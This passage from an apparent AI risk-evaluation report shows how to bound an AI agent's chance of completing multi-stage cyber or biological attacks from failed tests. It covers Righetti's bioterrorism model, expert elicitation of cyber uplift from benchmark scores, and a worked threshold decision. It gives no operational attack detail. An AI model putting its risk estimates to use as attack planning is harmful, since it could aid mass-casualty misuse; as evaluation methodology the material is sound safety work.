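The first figure is calculated from the agent's 40 failures, which do not show that its success rates are zero. If the agent had an 8.8% chance at each milestone, it would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰). Its chance of passing all four milestones in a row would be about 1 in 16,600 (0.0881⁴), and no other set of rates that fits the record equally well gives a higher chance.

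If every failure erases all progress, the agent can finish only with four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, such a run could begin at any attempt from the first to the 166th. Multiplying 166 by 1 in 16,600 gives just under 1%. For *k* milestones with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the general bound is

chance of finishing within *B* attempts ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The bound is slightly too conservative because it treats every attempt as a possible start of a new run, although some attempts continue an existing one. Correcting for this raises the limit to 185.

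If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, it has a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and a slightly more than 1% chance within 11. Within 169 attempts, the chance is more than 99.9%. The 40 failures are therefore reassuring if each failure resets the agent's progress, but almost worthless as evidence if it doesn't.

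Collecting more failures is practical only if failures erase everything. In that case, an evaluator would need nine failures at each milestone to cover 100 attempts at the same risk and confidence, compared with 111 at each if failures erase nothing. For a million attempts and a risk of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the evaluator would need a total of about 1,200 failures if they erase everything and 16 million if they erase nothing. Automated agents could plausibly make large numbers of attempts.

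Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. A company that detects an intruder may remove all their access, but the intruder still knows which flaw worked. A failed laboratory step may ruin materials without affecting the design. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give bounds for tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress since the last one. An evaluator who doesn't know what a failure would erase should assume that the agent keeps its progress, because that gives the more cautious limit.

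All of these limits rest on assumptions that evaluators can't check using the failed tests. The most important is that the agent's success rates from prepared states are at least as high as its rates in actual use, whatever has happened before. An agent would violate this assumption if it learned from its mistakes or reached a more favourable state than the evaluator had prepared. Another assumption is that the agent can't skip a milestone. This is a serious limitation because Højmark and colleagues' agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone.

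A hidden common cause can make both these limits and the simple product of stage scores wrong. If an agent can complete both stages of a task against 10% of targets and neither stage against the rest, the separate scores suggest a 1% chance of finishing in two attempts, but the real chance is 10%. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing each kind of target separately.

Finally, the rule applies only when the agent fails every test. If the agent succeeds in even one of the 40 tests, the evaluator needs another calculation.

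### Righetti's model of biological risk

Even a reliable success rate isn't an estimate of risk, because the harm also depends on how many people try and on what happens if they succeed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tried to supply the missing steps for one scenario. An individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model is a product of six numbers:

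expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

*A* is the number of people with the education and money to try. *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also handle practical problems such as avoiding detection. *R* is the share who would attempt it in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

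Righetti estimated how these numbers would change if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if it helped an extra 10% of science graduates in a trial make a virus. It would cross the second if graduates in a trial used it to write operational plans that security experts rated as satisfactory. The table shows his estimates, with arrows where AI changes the numbers.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
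|---|---|---|---|
| Number (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic (*E*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(Righetti's own table describes *O* as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who would succeed.)

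*L* accounts for people giving up. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to work on such a project for a month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. AI would therefore have to make success much quicker, as well as more likely, to help most of the people who might try.

With these numbers, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI could also help identify more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach about 52,000.

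### What drives the estimate

Righetti obtained his results from simulations that allow for uncertainty in each number. Multiplying the point estimates in the table gives almost the same answers, 0.16% and 1.14%, and lets us change one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Willingness to try | 0.20% |
| Laboratory success of science graduates only | 0.47% |
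| Laboratory success of all three groups | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success of all groups and willingness to try | 1.14% |

Laboratory success is the main cause of the total increase, but a trial whose result crossed the laboratory threshold would measure it only for science graduates. Their change accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest depends on assumptions that the trial would not test: that AI also doubles the success of people with PhDs, that ten times as many people without science degrees could succeed with its help, and that more people would attempt attacks if they were easier.

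The threshold for operational plans does not affect the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI advice would help people with this stage, but that those reaching it would be less able on average, because AI had helped them through the laboratory stage. He assumes that these effects cancel, which is a guess and another case of the problem of dependence between stages. If operational success fell by half for everyone without a PhD, the final figure would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

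With AI, the share of the risk from people with laboratory PhDs would also fall from about three quarters to about a fifth, while science graduates would account for 60%. Safeguards aimed mainly at people with specialist training would then miss most of the risk.

The chance that a release becomes an epidemic affects the absolute risk but not the factor by which AI multiplies it. Doubling this chance to 40% would double the estimates with and without AI, so AI would still multiply the risk by seven. A developer can largely ignore this parameter if it cares about relative increases, but not if it has a limit on absolute risk.

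Willingness to try is especially uncertain. For people with PhDs, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million a year, and no test of an AI model could narrow that hundredfold difference. The range for the final result is 0.15% to 12.75% with AI and 0.02% to 1.4% without it, so the two ranges overlap.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, which weakens their estimates as confirmation of his. He acknowledges that giving reviewers more information also risked anchoring them to his numbers.

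The difference is large enough to change a decision. Righetti takes $100 billion as the level of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and values a life at $8.75 million. His estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year comes to $105 billion, just above that level. The reviewers' medians rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000, and those 6,000 extra deaths come to about $53 billion. Both figures count only deaths, not other economic damage, and both have very wide ranges, so a developer shouldn't treat it as meaningful that one is above $100 billion and the other is below.

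The model also leaves out the larger groups that matter most for thresholds about expert teams. For example, Righetti excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five of its members worked on weapons. A version for such teams would have far fewer actors, each with a higher chance of success, and would need an estimate of how well the members of a team could work together.

### From benchmark scores to stage probabilities

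Righetti starts from a laboratory trial result, but most developers have benchmark scores instead. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to translate such scores into the success rate of one stage of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company and must develop and install malware. Without AI, the group would succeed 25% of the time.

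The experts looked at five challenges from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each one, they estimated the group's success rate if that challenge was the hardest its AI model could solve. They thought the models of the time would raise the rate to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%.

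The wide second range came mainly from a disagreement about what the challenges measure. The experts worked in two groups, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five. For a challenge that took the fastest team about four hours, the three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, and the two in the other both chose 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from such a model. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated challenges leave out.

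If nothing else about the attack changed, the end-to-end success rate would more than double based on the first group's answer, but rise by only about a third based on the second's. More testing with the same challenges couldn't resolve this disagreement, since both groups had the same test results. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely, including uplift trials. Some participants also felt that seeing the challenges in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

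A larger project followed in December, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. To estimate annual harm, it combined the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

The paper models an attack as a set of tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue, leaving out any whose failure would not stop the attack. The attack's success rate is the product of the tactics' conditional probabilities of success. Where either of two techniques is enough for a tactic, the paper treats them as independent alternatives.

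The experts estimated each tactic's success rate assuming that the previous tactic had succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives the correct overall success rate only if the experts took success at the previous tactic to mean that all the earlier ones had succeeded too.

Murray and colleagues found that the best models of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor was mainly responsible. AI increased the number of attacks in some scenarios, and their success or the damage they caused in others. However, the benchmarks did not cover some relevant skills, including persuasion, which many attacks depend on.

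Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to play five experts, and a human expert checked its answers. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the AI's stage probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total harm could be less than a tenth of the experts'. As in Righetti's model, much of the uncertainty came from factors that capability tests do not measure.

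The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to place risks in broad bands that each span a factor of ten or more. Such bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a single percentage. They would have put Righetti's and his reviewers' estimates close together instead of on opposite sides of a $100 billion threshold.

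### How developers have decided

Developers have used less formal methods than these models to decide whether a threshold has been reached. The Frontier Model Forum found no agreed rule for combining evidence. It reports that current best practice for cyber risks is a holistic assessment, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive.

Google ruled out the possibility that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the company's cyber threshold, giving more weight to the model's failure on the newer set of challenges than to its success on the older set. How convincing this is depends on whether the newer challenges test something an attacker can't avoid.

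Anthropic relied more on expert judgement when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It had to rely on judgement to some extent because no end-to-end test was possible.

Holistic judgement lets specialists consider dangers that no test covers and discount high scores from flawed tests. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer has applied the same standard to two models unless the developer says in advance which findings would change its conclusion. A stated rule also makes it easier to locate disagreements. Someone who rejects Murray and colleagues' estimate for a ransomware attack can identify the number they dispute, change it and see how the estimate changes.

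A developer could combine the approaches by publishing a rule before testing and explaining any decision to depart from it. The rule would also have to define words such as "significant", which the Forum says developers currently interpret for themselves.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical developer has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the autonomy threshold if it can complete an attack on a well-defended company network by itself at least 10% of the time. It reaches the uplift threshold if it at least doubles an expert team's chance of success. The developer tests a new model 40 times at each of five stages that an attack requires, and measures how often expert teams succeed at the same stages without the model.

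| Stage | Model alone | Expert teams alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 95% | 90% |
| Entry | 70% | 30% |
| Extending access | 80% | 75% |
| Evading detection | 0% | 60% |
| Final objective | 90% | 85% |

The developer first checks the score of zero on evasion. It removes the model's safeguards, gives the model better tools and ten times as many tokens, and repeats the 40 tests. The model fails them all again, so a lack of tools or tokens is a less likely explanation for the score.

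The developer next looks for other routes by running the model 20 times on a complete simulated network with active defenders. The first three stage scores predict that the model will reach the evasion stage in 53% of runs (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80), or about 11. The model reaches that stage in 11 runs, fails there every time, and never finds a way round it. The stage scores therefore look reasonably accurate, at least for this network.

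In the tests with the larger budget, the model has now failed all 51 attempts to evade detection. At 97.5% confidence, its success rate at evading detection is at most 7.0%. Multiplying this by the other four scores gives a success rate of at most 3.3% for a whole attack. This is below 10%, so the developer can conclude that the model has not reached the autonomy threshold.

The conclusion would change if the threshold covered repeated attacks. At 3.3% per attack, someone who attacked 20 similar companies would succeed at least once about half the time. To show that this chance is below 1%, the developer would need to see the model fail about 3,500 evasion tests. The model's true success rate may well be zero, but 51 tests can't establish that.

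For the uplift threshold, the evasion score no longer matters, because the experts can handle that stage themselves. Multiplying the teams' scores gives a 10.3% chance of success without the model. If they could use the model at every stage where it scored higher than they did, their chance would be 28.7%, or 2.8 times as high. Most of the increase comes from entry, the teams' bottleneck. Using the model at that stage alone would raise their chance to 24.1%.

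The estimate assumes that the teams would make good use of the model. If they used it for only half of their attempts at entry, their success rate at entry would be 50%, and their overall chance of success would fall just short of doubling. Sampling error matters less, since 28 successes in 40 tests are consistent with a true rate of roughly 55% to 82%.

A trial of complete attacks could test this assumption directly. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10.3% to 28.7%, the developer would need about 70 teams with the model and 70 without it, or 700 people with five specialists per team. A trial of entry alone would need only about 23 teams in each group to detect an increase from 30% to 70%, and it would test the most doubtful part of the estimate.

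The developer should run the smaller trial and treat the uplift threshold as reached until it has the results. It can reconsider if teams with the model succeed at entry much less than half the time. Another failure by the model to evade detection would not be a reason to reconsider.
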